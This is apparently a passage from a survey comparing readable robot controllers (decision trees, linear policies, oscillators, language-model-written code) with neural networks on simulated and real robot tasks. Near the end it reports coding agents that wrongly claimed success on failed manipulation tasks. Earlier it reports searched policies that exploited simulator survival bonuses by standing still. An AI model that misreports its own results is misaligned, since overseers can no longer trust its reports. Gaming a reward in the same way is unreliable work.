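Like OMDT, DTPAYNT needs a complete model with finitely many states. It handles hundreds of thousands of states, far more than OMDT, but dividing each of HalfCheetah's 17 measurements into just ten levels would produce 10^17. Researchers have to train trees for robots by trial and error instead.

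After every 10,000 training steps, Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, uses PPO's advantage estimates to calculate how the probability of each action should change in each recorded state. It then fits a new tree from scratch to the adjusted probabilities. When training ends, each leaf keeps only its most probable action. SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, instead trains the tree itself with gradients. It uses an ordinary tree with hard thresholds, but computes updates as if the rounding steps left their inputs unchanged. The tree is therefore discrete throughout training, which avoids the collapse on conversion that Hu and colleagues observed. Both methods use a neural network to estimate values during training and discard it afterwards.

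The first three rows of this table come from Vos and Verwer, who limited all trees to 16 leaves. The last two rows come from Marton and colleagues. Where a study trained two networks, the network column shows the better one.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 414 | 444 | 599 |
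| Pendulum, two torques | −628 | −207 | −149 |
| Pendulum, any torque | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Neither copying a network nor training a tree directly is consistently better. On the pendulum, direct training was far better in one study and far worse in the other. The quality of a copy depends on the teacher. In a grid-navigation task, Vos and Verwer's teacher and its copy both scored 0, while DTPO reached 49 and a network trained with PPO reached 53. In their pendulum test, both trees had the same budget, so at least 421 points of DTPO's loss came from failing to find a better tree that existed.

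The lander result probably has the same cause. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 leaves, and scored −57. Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees scored 185 with 29 leaves and 206 with 32. Their lander had adjustable thrust, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a small tree can land the craft and that SYMPOL's million training steps did not produce one.

Cart-pole swing-up, where the pole starts by hanging down, is a better candidate for a real representation gap. At 16 leaves, both methods fell well short of the best network, and returns kept improving as Vos and Verwer allowed more leaves. They give the size needed for near-optimal performance as 64 leaves in the text but as 128 or more in a figure caption. Two different search methods needed large trees, which is some evidence, though not proof, that good small ones don't exist.

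Neither study included HalfCheetah or Walker2d, and Vos and Verwer's method handles only a fixed list of actions. So the studies don't yet show how well direct training works on the tasks where copied trees lose the most. Marton and colleagues write that trees may not be ideal for tasks governed by physical relationships. Their trees did better in grid worlds, where the measurements are categories such as "wall" or "lava". On one lava course, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

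### Whether a tree with 1,800 nodes is readable

The performance cost of using a readable tree depends on how many leaves a person can read. Vos and Verwer write that their 29-node swing-up tree may be too large to interpret completely, although they could explain its main branches. For example, when the cart is far to the left, it moves back to the right unless the pole is about to fall.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained networks to steer a team of simulated drones across a 20 × 20 grid to catch three targets. They then distilled each drone's network into a decision tree of depth 15 with about 1,800 tests. The tree chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time, and reducing its depth to 10 lowered agreement to 91.2%. Agreement was only 78.2% when the tree used just the drone's 14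 raw measurements, without the features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target.

A tree that matches the network's action 97.9% of the time still differs on about four actions in a 200-step episode, and each can lead to states the network would have avoided. The networks caught all three targets in 48.2% of episodes. Farooq and Iqbal's formal model of the trees, which adds some random errors at the leaves, gives 43.8%.

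A person can check one decision of such a tree with at most 15 comparisons. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds per test would take five hours, and the reader would have to remember how the branches relate. The equivalent rule list would have about 1,800 rules with up to 15 conditions each. Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves near collisions. An auditor can understand such a subtree and use it to check one known hazard, but may miss odd behaviour elsewhere in the tree. Verification software covers the whole tree, but only for the properties that someone has specified.

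Reading a small tree can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. Marton and colleagues trained SYMPOL on a grid world in which the goal was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but its few tests showed that it only followed the wall and avoided lava, without checking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, both the tree and the neural policies got stuck. Training with random positions produced a new tree that did check for the goal.

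Software can verify a tree with 1,800 nodes, but the tree exceeds any readability budget meant for people. It may also be larger than necessary. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with a tree of 236 tests, made by a tool that converts a given policy into a tree, and reduced it to 22 tests while losing less than 1% of the best possible performance. Their model had 1.5 million states, but the states were discrete. On HalfCheetah, where states are continuous, a tree with 1,024 leaves already loses 44% of the network's return, and one with 16 or 32 leaves would probably lose more.

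## Controllers written as formulas and code by search or by language models

Decision trees lose a lot of performance on running robots partly because each leaf outputs a constant. A formula avoids this loss because its output can vary smoothly with the measurements, but someone has to find the right formula. Most evidence on how well this works comes from simulated robots whose controllers receive exact joint angles and speeds. Programs and networks usually share this interface, so interface differences don't affect the comparison as they can for scripts that act from camera images.

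The standard tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They include Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs, confined to a plane), HalfCheetah, Ant (four legs), Swimmer and Humanoid.

### Linear policies and random search

The simplest formula for such a robot sets each motor's command to a weighted sum of all the measurements. HalfCheetah has 17 measurements and six motors, so its linear policy has 102 weights. Mania, Guy and Recht used augmented random search to find such weights in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018).

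1. Start with every gain at zero.
2. Draw several random sets of small changes to the gains.
3. For each set, run the robot once with the changes added and once with them subtracted, and record both returns.
4. Move the gains towards the sets that did better when added and away from those that did better when subtracted, in proportion to the difference in return. Then go back to step 2.

The full method also rescales the measurements to similar ranges, shrinks the steps when returns vary widely, and discards the least promising sets of changes. Without the rescaling, Mania and colleagues couldn't train a linear policy for the humanoid. The method needs only the total return of each run, so it can tune the numbers in any program, including an if-else program whose output changes abruptly.

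The best linear policies scored 3,909 on Hopper, 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid. The last two scores were far higher than any others Mania and colleagues had seen in the literature, including those of neural networks.

Typical runs were much worse than the best ones. On Walker2d, linear policies averaged 894 after one million simulated steps and 4,205 after five million. All these policies have the same form, with 102 adjustable gains, so at least 10,000 points of the shortfall at one million steps came from the search failing to find better gains. Across 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on the other tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

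On HalfCheetah, linear policies averaged 5,024 after ten million steps, compared with about 11,500 for a network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method that reuses old experience. Luck affected results less on HalfCheetah than on any other task, so an unlucky search is a less likely explanation for the gap. This suggests, but does not prove, that linear policies cannot represent a controller as good as the network's on this task.

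The scores are also questionable. Several tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. The humanoid gets 5 points a step, so it can score almost 5,000 in a 1,000-step episode by standing still. Random search kept finding policies that did this until Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. Recht, one of those colleagues, wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. If he is right, a program that matches a network on these tasks may only be as good at exploiting the simulator.

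### Oscillators that ignore the robot's state

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the measurements from the formula as well. Each joint follows a wave:

```
target angle of joint i = a_i * sin(phase + s_i) + b_i
```

Here a_i is how far the joint swings, b_i is the middle of its swing, and s_i is its timing relative to the other joints. The phase advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, which lets a leg swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. The HalfCheetah controller has 19 parameters in total. A simple inner loop reads the joint angles to turn the targets into motor torques, but Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the robot.

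The Swimmer program moves both joints in a sine wave at 0.62 cycles per second, with the second joint a twentieth of a cycle behind the first. These oscillators scored 356, and a SAC network scored 240. On the other four tasks, SAC scored far higher when both had one million training steps. Tripling the search budget raised the oscillators' return from 2,400 to 4,003 on HalfCheetah and from 1,508 to 2,500 on Walker2d, so at least about 1,600 and 1,000 points of the original losses were due to too little search.

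When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor, SAC's performance fell quickly, but the performance of the oscillators, which ignore the sensors, didn't change. A SAC network trained with that noise learned to ignore the sensor, which wasn't needed for the task. Random pushes did hurt the oscillators, because they can't detect that the robot is falling.

Raffin and colleagues also tried both controllers on a real cat-sized robot with four legs and springs in its joints. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the robot, because it sent jerky commands that the real motors couldn't follow well. The oscillators reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. The researchers deliberately didn't use domain randomisation, the usual remedy for this problem, so the test shows that simple programs transfer more easily without it, but not how they compare with a network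 trained with it.

### Features from a language model, gains from random search

A person has to choose the form of a linear policy or an oscillator. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, left this choice to a language model and used random search only for the numbers. Their controller is

```
u = clip( W * phi(o, t) )
```

where o is the list of measurements, t is the number of steps since the start, and phi is a list of features, each a short piece of Python that the language model wrote. W is a matrix with one row per motor and one column per feature, and "clip" keeps the commands within the motors' limits.

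For HalfCheetah, phi has 14 features, so W has 84 numbers. The features include the body's height and pitch, the forward speed, the sum of the back leg's joint angles, the sum of the front leg's, the difference between the two legs, the pitch multiplied by the forward speed, and two clocks that oscillate at different rates. After fitting, most of the weight was on the features that describe the robot's current state, and little was on the clocks.

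The language model writes the features from a description of the measurements and 40 sample steps in which the robot moved at random. The prompt encourages it to include features that might not help, since the search can give useless ones a weight near zero. Augmented random search then fits the weights W for these features. Ahmed and colleagues repeat this with six separately written feature lists and keep the best controller. The language model gets no feedback on how its features scored, so the search over structures consists of six independent attempts.

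Their results on the MuJoCo tasks are medians over several runs. Two of the methods they compared against have a language model write a simulation of the task and then plan in it, and the table shows the better one. CQL is a reinforcement-learning method that learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by practising. The last column shows the results of a planner with access to the true simulator.

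| Task | Code to Control | Planning with a written simulation | CQL | Planning with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 137 | 229 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −1 | 893 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 278 | 335 |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 28 | 318 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 393 | 1,861 |
| Ant | 1,004 | 448 | 998 | 1,305 |
| Humanoid standing up | 127,370 | 29,715 | 51,046 | 138,076 |
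| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 15 | 67 | 43 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,359 | 100 | 164 | 242 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | −9.2 | −7.0 | −11.5 | −6.8 |

The method beat CQL on all ten tasks and the planner with the true simulator on six. However, the main text doesn't compare it with any network trained by practising on these tasks, which is the comparison that matters for the interpretability tax. CQL is a weak substitute because it scored 67 out of 1,000 on the inverted pendulum, where the network that Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled into a tree got the maximum score.

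Some of the scores also overstate how well the robots move. The humanoid scored 473 points but moved slightly backwards, with a median displacement of −0.44 metres. Its survival bonus was 512 points at 5 points a step, so it must have fallen over after about 100 of the 1,000 steps. The hopper and the walker stayed up for all 1,000 steps, which earned each about 1,000 points of survival bonus, but they moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, and their controllers do move the robots. The HalfCheetah program moves its robot 213 metres at 4.25 metres per second.

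Ahmed and colleagues report all of this themselves. Setting their returns beside those of the earlier studies shows how much performance is missing.

| Task | Oscillators, Raffin and colleagues | Language-model features, Ahmed and colleagues | Best linear policy, Mania and colleagues | SAC network, Raffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,155 | 3,909 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 3,959 | 6,722 | 10,538 |
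| Walker2d | 1,508 | 1,389 | 11,389 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,004 | 5,146 | 4,514 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 321 | 365 | 240 |

These numbers come from different versions of the tasks and different amounts of training. The SAC network and the oscillators were trained for one million steps, while the linear column shows the best result over many settings and longer runs. Even so, on every task except HalfCheetah, the language model's features did worse than oscillators that do not respond to the robot's balance, and on all five tasks they did worse than plain linear policies.

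One reason may be that the features discard information. The HalfCheetah program takes the sum of the back leg's three joint angles as input, so it can't distinguish a bent thigh from a bent shin, whereas the linear policy receives each angle separately. The search may also have covered too few program structures, and Ahmed and colleagues' other experiments suggest that revising programs helps. In the video game Pong, the language model did get feedback on how its program had played. It changed the paddle's target from the ball's current position to its predicted position five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. But revising doesn't always help, since 72% of episodes across their Atari games scored below the best program found so far.

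### Controllers written by coding agents in an hour

Some researchers use the term heuristic learning for a process in which a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, writes a controller and then repeatedly tests it in simulation, reads the results and rewrites the code. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had language models write navigation code for a wheeled robot. GPT-4.1's first attempt failed the tests in all five runs, but with feedback from the tests it produced a working controller within seven attempts in every run.

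*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of heuristic learning for control. The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 simulated systems, including a two-link arm, a lunar lander, a platoon of 20 vehicles, and the MuJoCo hopper, walker and humanoid. Three of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5) worked on the tasks in 330 sessions. Each session starts with a controller that does nothing and lasts at most an hour. The model must write a single Python file that turns measurements into motor commands, and may not use neural networks or gradient-based learning.

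During the session, the agent can test its controller on five seeds, which are numbers that fix the random details of an episode. The final grading uses up to 40 other seeds and, on the harder tasks, several altered versions of the robot. In simplified form, a controller passes if

```
P(it meets the movement requirement) >= 0.9     for every version of the robot
average return >= 0.9 * the network's return    where the task requires it
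```

This goal is stricter than the one in domain randomisation, which improves the average result over all versions and can allow a bad result on one of them.

The agents passed 215 of the 330 sessions. By a count from the results table, they passed 123 of 131 sessions on the ten systems without legs, where they used textbook methods such as the linear quadratic regulator, and 92 of 199 on the hopper, walker and humanoid. The most relevant tasks here are the "parity" tasks, in which the controller must cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of a neural network's return.

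| Robot | Distance required | Return required | Network's return | Sessions passed | Best program's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 18 m | 3,179 | 3,532 | 1 of 9 | 3,450 |
| Walker2d | 20 m | 4,231 | 4,701 | 3 of 9 | 5,265 |
| Humanoid | 15 m | 5,020 | 5,579 | 3 of 9 | 6,315 |

So programs that match the networks exist on all three robots, but an agent usually fails to find one in an hour. The counts are also noisy. When Wei and colleagues removed the agents' parameter-tuning tool, the number of passes on the hopper rose from one to three.

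On the hopper and walker, the passing controllers were mostly linear policies with a gait clock, whose gains the agent found with a random search it wrote itself. On the humanoid, all the passing controllers were known walking methods. SIMBICON, for example, cycles through the phases of a step. In each phase every joint aims at a set angle, and the controller shifts the swinging leg's target according to how far the body is from the supporting foot and how fast it is moving, so a robot that starts to fall forward takes a longer step. Other controllers place the foot further ahead the faster the robot moves, or compute where it would have to step to come to a stop.

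### Sessions that failed

Many failures were search failures. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller met the 90% mark in its last run on the five visible seeds but failed on the grading seeds. Wei and colleagues calculate that five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence), whereas 40 out of 40 limit it to about 7%. An agent that had run more tests might have noticed the problem.

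Agents passed much more often when they started from a controller that had already passed an easier task. On a task that required the humanoid to cover 8 metres, they passed in 7 of 8 sessions when they started from such a controller and in 4 of 9 when they started from nothing. On the 15-metre version, they passed in 7 of 9 and 2 of 10 sessions, respectively. The allowed programs were the same in both cases, so the difference is due to search.

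The benchmark's 15-minute grading limit also excluded, in practice, an important kind of controller, model predictive control. Agents submitted it 14 times on the legged robots, and it never passed because each controller simulated the robot inside its own loop and exceeded the limit. Those results don't show how well the method would have performed with more computing time.

### Changes in the physics and pushes

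Wei and colleagues re-tested the controllers that had passed the parity tasks, this time with a 20% heavier torso, 30% lower friction, 20% weaker motors, or 10% stronger gravity. With the weaker motors, each of the seven controllers failed all 16 of its test runs. Most of them failed under other changes too, and all three linear policies failed every run under every change. The networks also have this problem, but less so on the humanoid, where the SAC network still passed 62.5% of its runs with weaker motors.

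The agents did much better when the task required robustness from the start. For the humanoid, Wei and colleagues also trained two SAC networks with domain randomisation, one with varied physics and pushes, the other with added sensor noise and delay. The table gives the result of the randomised network that they report for each task.

| What the humanoid had to do | Ordinary network | Randomised network | Program sessions passed |
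|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 3 m under four physics changes | fails | passes | 6 of 9 |
| Cover 8 m with a return of 5,020 under five changes | passes | fails | 2 of 9 |
| Walk 3 m under physics changes, noise and delay | fails | fails by one seed | 3 of 9 |
| Walk 3 m under pushes of 100 newtons | fails | passes | 0 of 9 |
| All of these disturbances at once | fails | fails by one seed | 0 of 9 |

The second row is the paper's main result in favour of programs. Two SIMBICON controllers were both fast and robust, with returns of 6,027 and 5,624, whereas the randomised network was too slow in some conditions. But the ordinary network also passes this task, because Wei and colleagues built the task from the disturbances that this network could already survive. The separate test with weaker motors is fairer evidence for the two programs, which passed it while the ordinary network failed.

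Networks have their clearest advantage on the 100-newton push task, where the best program stayed up and moved forward on 67.5% of the seeds and the randomised network did so on 95%. It isn't clear whether this is a representation gap. Wei and colleagues write that the best program for the combined task survived the pushes on 97% of the seeds and failed only with noise and delay. If those were the same 100-newton pushes, that program would have passed the push task, and the nine failures on that task would be due to search.

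### How strong the reference networks are

ControlHarbor's parity result depends on a comparison with networks that are not very strong, each from a single training run. The walker network's return of 4,701 is less than half of what the best linear policy reached in 2018, although that was on an older version of the task. The humanoid network never covered 15 metres in the tests. The return required on the humanoid task, 5,020, is barely more than a humanoid would get for standing still, so the difficulty comes mostly from the distance requirement. Mania and colleagues had used a threshold of 6,000 because standing still earns so much.

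The comparison is also between the best of nine sessions and a single trained network. The best of nine networks would probably have performed better. On the hopper, the network trained with randomised physics passed none of its tests even after two million steps, while programs passed the robust walking task in six of nine sessions. A network that passes no tests probably wasn't trained well, so this is weak evidence that programs are better on the hopper.

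The choice of tasks also matters, because ControlHarbor leaves out HalfCheetah, on which trees, oscillators and linear policies all lost at least a third of the network's return. HalfCheetah doesn't count falling over as failure and rewards only speed, so a merely adequate gait scores less well there.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark runs entirely in simulation, that its graders don't prove stability, that all three models come from one company, and that three sessions per model and task are too few to estimate success rates. Two of the four authors work at EQT, an investment firm in Stockholm, one at the company Redpine and one at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The group released the tasks, the passing controllers and the grades but not the session transcripts, so outsiders can verify that a controller works but not how the agent found it.

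### Fluid flow

A study outside robotics found similar results with a better-matched comparison. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had coding agents write controllers for tasks such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The agents received the same amount of simulation time as the networks. Of 13 benchmarks, the programs beat the best network on eight, matched it on two and did worse on three.

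One of their programs controls waves in a thin film of falling liquid. It describes the shape of the incoming wave with four numbers, including its average height and curvature, and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to reach the jet. When Garnier and colleagues moved from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed only a few constants, including the delay, which fell to 8 steps.

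### Whether a searched gain matrix is readable

Wei and colleagues banned neural networks so that an engineer could read, check and modify every controller. SIMBICON meets this standard because an engineer can see which phase of the step a number belongs to and what will happen if it changes. The linear policies that passed the hopper and walker tests are less clearly readable.

The cart-pole formula has five gains, while a linear policy for the walker has 102, or about half that many independent gains if the two legs mirror each other, as in the agents' designs. Each gain has a clear meaning, such as how strongly the left knee responds to the body's pitch. But the walking comes from all the gains acting together through contact with the ground, so a reader can't work it out by looking at them one at a time.

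The problem is worse for the humanoid. The version Mania and colleagues used has 376 measurements and 17 motors, so a linear policy has 6,392 gains, more than the 4,610 numbers in Vos and Verwer's cart-pole network. Their random search found humanoids that hop on one leg, walk backwards or spin, and probably no one could tell these gaits apart by reading the matrices. The readability of Ahmed and colleagues' matrix W is somewhere in between, since its 84 numbers apply to 14 features with names and comments.

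If the readability budget excluded searched gain matrices, ControlHarbor's parity tasks would have four passes in 27 sessions instead of seven, because the hopper's only parity pass and two of the walker's three were linear policies. The walker's remaining pass is a SIMBICON controller with a return of 4,429, or 94% of the network's. On the hopper, the best passing program that was not a linear policy scored 2,652, about 75% of the network's return, but its task required only 2,500, so the agent had no reason to go further. The humanoid results would not change.

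## Programs that must act from camera images

The programs for simulated walking robots read exact joint angles and speeds. A robot arm clearing a kitchen counter relies on cameras, and no sensor gives it a cup's position as a number. A readable program needs such numbers, and in practice a neural network extracts them from the images. The loss in performance can then come from the network's mistakes, from information missing from its output, or from the program.

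### From pixels to a list of objects

A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. A linear policy from that image to the seven joints of an arm would have about 6.5 million gains, a thousand times as many as the humanoid's unreadable matrix. The problem with a decision tree is that a single pixel means very little. If the tree tests whether the pixel in row 140 and column 212 is red, moving a cup by a few centimetres or switching on a lamp can change the result. People can't write down a short rule for recognising a cup, even though they recognise cups easily. Short rules do work when an engineer controls the scene, for example when every part is red and the conveyor belt is black.

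Programs therefore read a summary that a perception module extracts from the image. The Atari programs of Ahmed and colleagues, for example, receive a list of objects with the type, centre, size and velocity of each. A short program that read raw pixels would have a very large representation gap. The perception module removes most of this gap but may add an interface gap, because the program receives only the module's output.

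*HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng et al., 2026) describes how such a module locates objects for a system in which a language model controls robot arms by writing Python.

1. The code requests an object in a few words, such as "bottle". SAM 3, a neural network that outlines objects in images, returns an outline for each match.
2. Each outline, together with the known position of the camera, defines a cone of space that must contain the object. The cones from two or three cameras overlap in a small region.
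3. Ordinary geometry code fits a box to that region. The box gives the object's centre and size, the angle at which the gripper should close, and an estimate of the error.

The result is one line of text, such as a red cup about 7 cm wide at certain coordinates, accurate to 3 mm. It leaves out the cup's weight and how slippery it is, and describes the shape only crudely, as a box. In about nine of ten episodes on one benchmark, the language model wrote no image-processing code of its own. More than half of the exceptions came from two tasks with T-shaped blocks, which a box describes badly.

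### How location errors multiply

Suppose a robot has to pick up two objects and put each in a particular place, which requires four correct locations. If the perception module gets each location right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. A program that acts on the first estimates can't succeed more often than that, however good its code is. A neural policy given the same four estimates would have the same limit.

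The maximum success rate is higher if the robot notices a wrong location and looks again. With one retry per step, a step fails only if both estimates are wrong. This happens with probability 0.01, so the whole task succeeds 96% of the time. This calculation assumes that the robot detects every error and that the second estimate is independent of the first. The success rate is lower if the robot misses some errors or tends to repeat them.

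| What happens after a wrong location | Success per step | Success over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.90 | 66% |
| The robot notices 70% of errors and retries once | 0.963 | 86% |
| It notices every error, but the retry works only half the time | 0.95 | 81% |
| It notices every error, and the retry is independent | 0.99 | 96% |

The third row may be more realistic than the fourth, because a network that misses a transparent cup once will probably miss it again from the same angle. Moving the camera helps. A VLA does not depend on a separate step to locate the object, and it can correct its motion as new images arrive, which is a little like retrying continuously.

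*VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to revise a program during a task when the positions of objects are already known. The system gave the language model GPT-5.5 the true position of every relevant object, taken from the simulator, along with images from two cameras. The model wrote a Python function that turned these positions and the arm's state into joint commands. In one version, the model wrote the function once and the robot ran it for the whole 500-step episode. In the other, the model looked at the scene again every 50 steps and rewrote the function.

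The single function succeeded on 2 of 57 tasks (3.5%) and the rewritten functions on 20 (35.1%). Naouali and colleagues write that the confidence intervals of the two versions don't overlap in any of their three groups of tasks. However, each task had only one episode, and recalculating the intervals for the ten object-picking tasks gives overlapping ranges of 2–40% for the single function and 31–83% for the rewritten ones. The overall difference is still too large to be due to chance.

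In this test, the single function failed almost everywhere even though it read perfect positions at every step. Its failures therefore came from bad code, such as code that closed the gripper a centimetre short, so that it lifted nothing. Rewriting the code fixed 27.3% of failed grasps, far fewer than the calculation above, which assumes independent retries, would suggest.

### Scripts with less and less help

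In 2023 Liang and colleagues introduced Code as Policies, in which a language model writes robot scripts that combine perception and motion functions. Early systems of this kind often gave the model powerful functions, such as one that stacks a list of objects in order. Fu and colleagues point out that such functions make it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the language model and how much from the person who wrote the functions, so their benchmark removes these functions in stages.

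| Tier | Locations | Functions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | true, from the simulator | high-level | none |
| S2 | estimated from images | high-level | none |
| S3 | estimated | low-level, with examples of use | none |
| S4 | estimated | low-level, no examples | none |
| M1 | estimated | high-level | printed output and error messages |
| M2 | estimated | high-level | the same, plus camera images |
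| M3 | estimated | high-level | the same as M1, plus a text description of what changed |
| M4 | estimated | low-level, with examples of use | the same as M3 |

In tiers S1 to S4, the model writes one script and the robot runs it. In M1 to M4, the model can write more code after seeing the result.

Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg and handing an object from one arm to the other. Average success fell at every stage from S1 to S4. The drop from S1 to S2 is due to imperfect perception, since the functions stay equally convenient. The later drops occur because good scripts are harder to write from basic parts. Low-level scripts also crashed more often, but this explains only part of the decline.

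Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote scripts with the same functions. After debugging, their scripts succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no language model matched this with a single script in S4. People and models had the same functions and perception, so the difference in their success rates is search gap. Fu and colleagues also showed that training can reduce this gap. They rewarded a small language model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, for scripts that worked in simulation. The figures below are success rates over 100 simulated and 25 real trials per task.

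| | Lift a cube, simulated | Stack cubes, simulated | Wipe a spill, simulated | Lift a cube, real | Stack cubes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 4% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| After training | 80% | 44% | 93% | 84% | 76% |
| Human experts | 93% | 73% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

The model's scripts received true positions during training, but the gains carried over to noisy perception and to a real arm. This transfer is possible because a perception module that works in both simulation and the real world handles the appearance of the real kitchen or laboratory, so the script doesn't need to process it.

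Feedback also helped, depending on its form. Error messages and printed values (M1) improved most models, but adding raw camera images (M2) made the scripts worse than in M1. When a separate model instead described in words what had changed in the scene (M3), success was higher than in either M1 or M2. Fu and colleagues suspect the images hurt because developers rarely train models on code together with pictures of a robot executing it. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to newer ones, which read images directly in the studies below.

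Fu and colleagues built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that combined the text descriptions with a library of nine helper functions and several parallel attempts at each piece of code. It used only low-level functions and matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks. But it could look at the result and try again, while the human scripts ran only once.

A second look helped in a harder test, where a wheeled humanoid had to find a radio on a table and pick it up. The human-written script reached the table in 88% of 25 trials but picked up the radio in 36%, mainly because the robot came so close that it lost sight of the radio or saw it badly. CaP-Agent0 moved back for a better view and picked up the radio in 56%. With so few trials, the exact difference is uncertain.

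### Language models that locate objects themselves

A language model that can interpret images might not need SAM 3. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removed the specialist perception modules, the depth cameras and the ready-made grasps. The model picks a point on an object in several camera images, and a geometry tool calculates the point's position in space. The model then chooses where to grasp, writes the code, looks at the result and decides when the task is finished.

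Nine combinations of model and harness (the software that connects the model to the robot) attempted 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, three times each. Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the Codex command-line tool did best, solving 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 5 reached 49.3% and 45.3% with two harnesses, and no other combination exceeded 20%.

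Lyu and colleagues assigned each of the 491 failures to the earliest stage at which something went wrong.

| Where the attempt failed | All nine combinations | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmed arrival at the right place | 280 | 8 |
| Arrived, but never had control of the object | 77 | 12 (with the row below) |
| Controlled the object, but didn't finish the step or lost the result | 122 | |
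| Only the final gripper position was wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Unclear | 6 | 0 |

More than half of all failures happened before the robot reached the object, which suggests that the weaker models couldn't locate it. Most of the best model's failures, 12 in all, involved grasping, placing or keeping the object where it belonged.

The agents also had to report whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, wrongly reported success in three and ran out of budget in the other three. Opus 5 with the benchmark's standard harness wrongly reported success in 13 of 38 failures. An agent that wrongly reports success won't retry, so these systems can't reach the 96% success rate that perfect failure detection would allow.

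The benchmark has one fixed scene per task, so the three attempts measure how much the agent's performance varies on the same layout, not how well it handles new ones. It also has no VLA baseline, so its scores can't show whether code performs worse than a neural policy.

### Coding agents and VLAs on the same tasks

LIBERO-PRO does allow such a comparison. It modifies simulated household tasks on which researchers commonly train VLAs. In the position tests, objects swap places. In the instruction tests, the robot must handle a different object in the same scene, such as the frying pan instead of the moka pot. Fu and colleagues ran CaP-Agent0 on 30 of these tasks and compared it with three VLAs. The table gives the fraction of successful episodes.

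| Test | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, object set | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Position, goal set | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Position, spatial set | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Instruction, object set | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Instruction, goal set | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Instruction, spatial set | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent scored highest on all three instruction tests, where π0.5 almost never succeeded. π0.5, the newest of the three VLAs, scored highest on two of the three position tests. All the scores were low. The agent failed four times out of five, which is too often for a usable robot controller, and the VLAs' zeros mostly reflect how poorly they handled tasks unlike their training data.

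Later agents did much better. Gao and colleagues report that HexaShell, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 78.3% of LIBERO-PRO episodes without task-specific instructions. The best VLA on the benchmark's public leaderboard reached 53%. The two figures cover different sets of changes, and Gao and colleagues ran their own test, so the comparison is approximate.

The broadest comparison comes from *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks test five abilities: coping with new scenes and clutter, precision, long sequences, memory and following open-ended instructions. The benchmark's team tests submitted systems on hidden layouts. The table shows success rates in percent from the leaderboard of 30 October 2026, as Gao and colleagues reproduce them, followed by their own results for HexaShell on public layouts.

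| System | Type | Overall | New scenes | Precision | Long sequences | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q0-Preview | agent | 68.9 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 93.7 | 75.0 |
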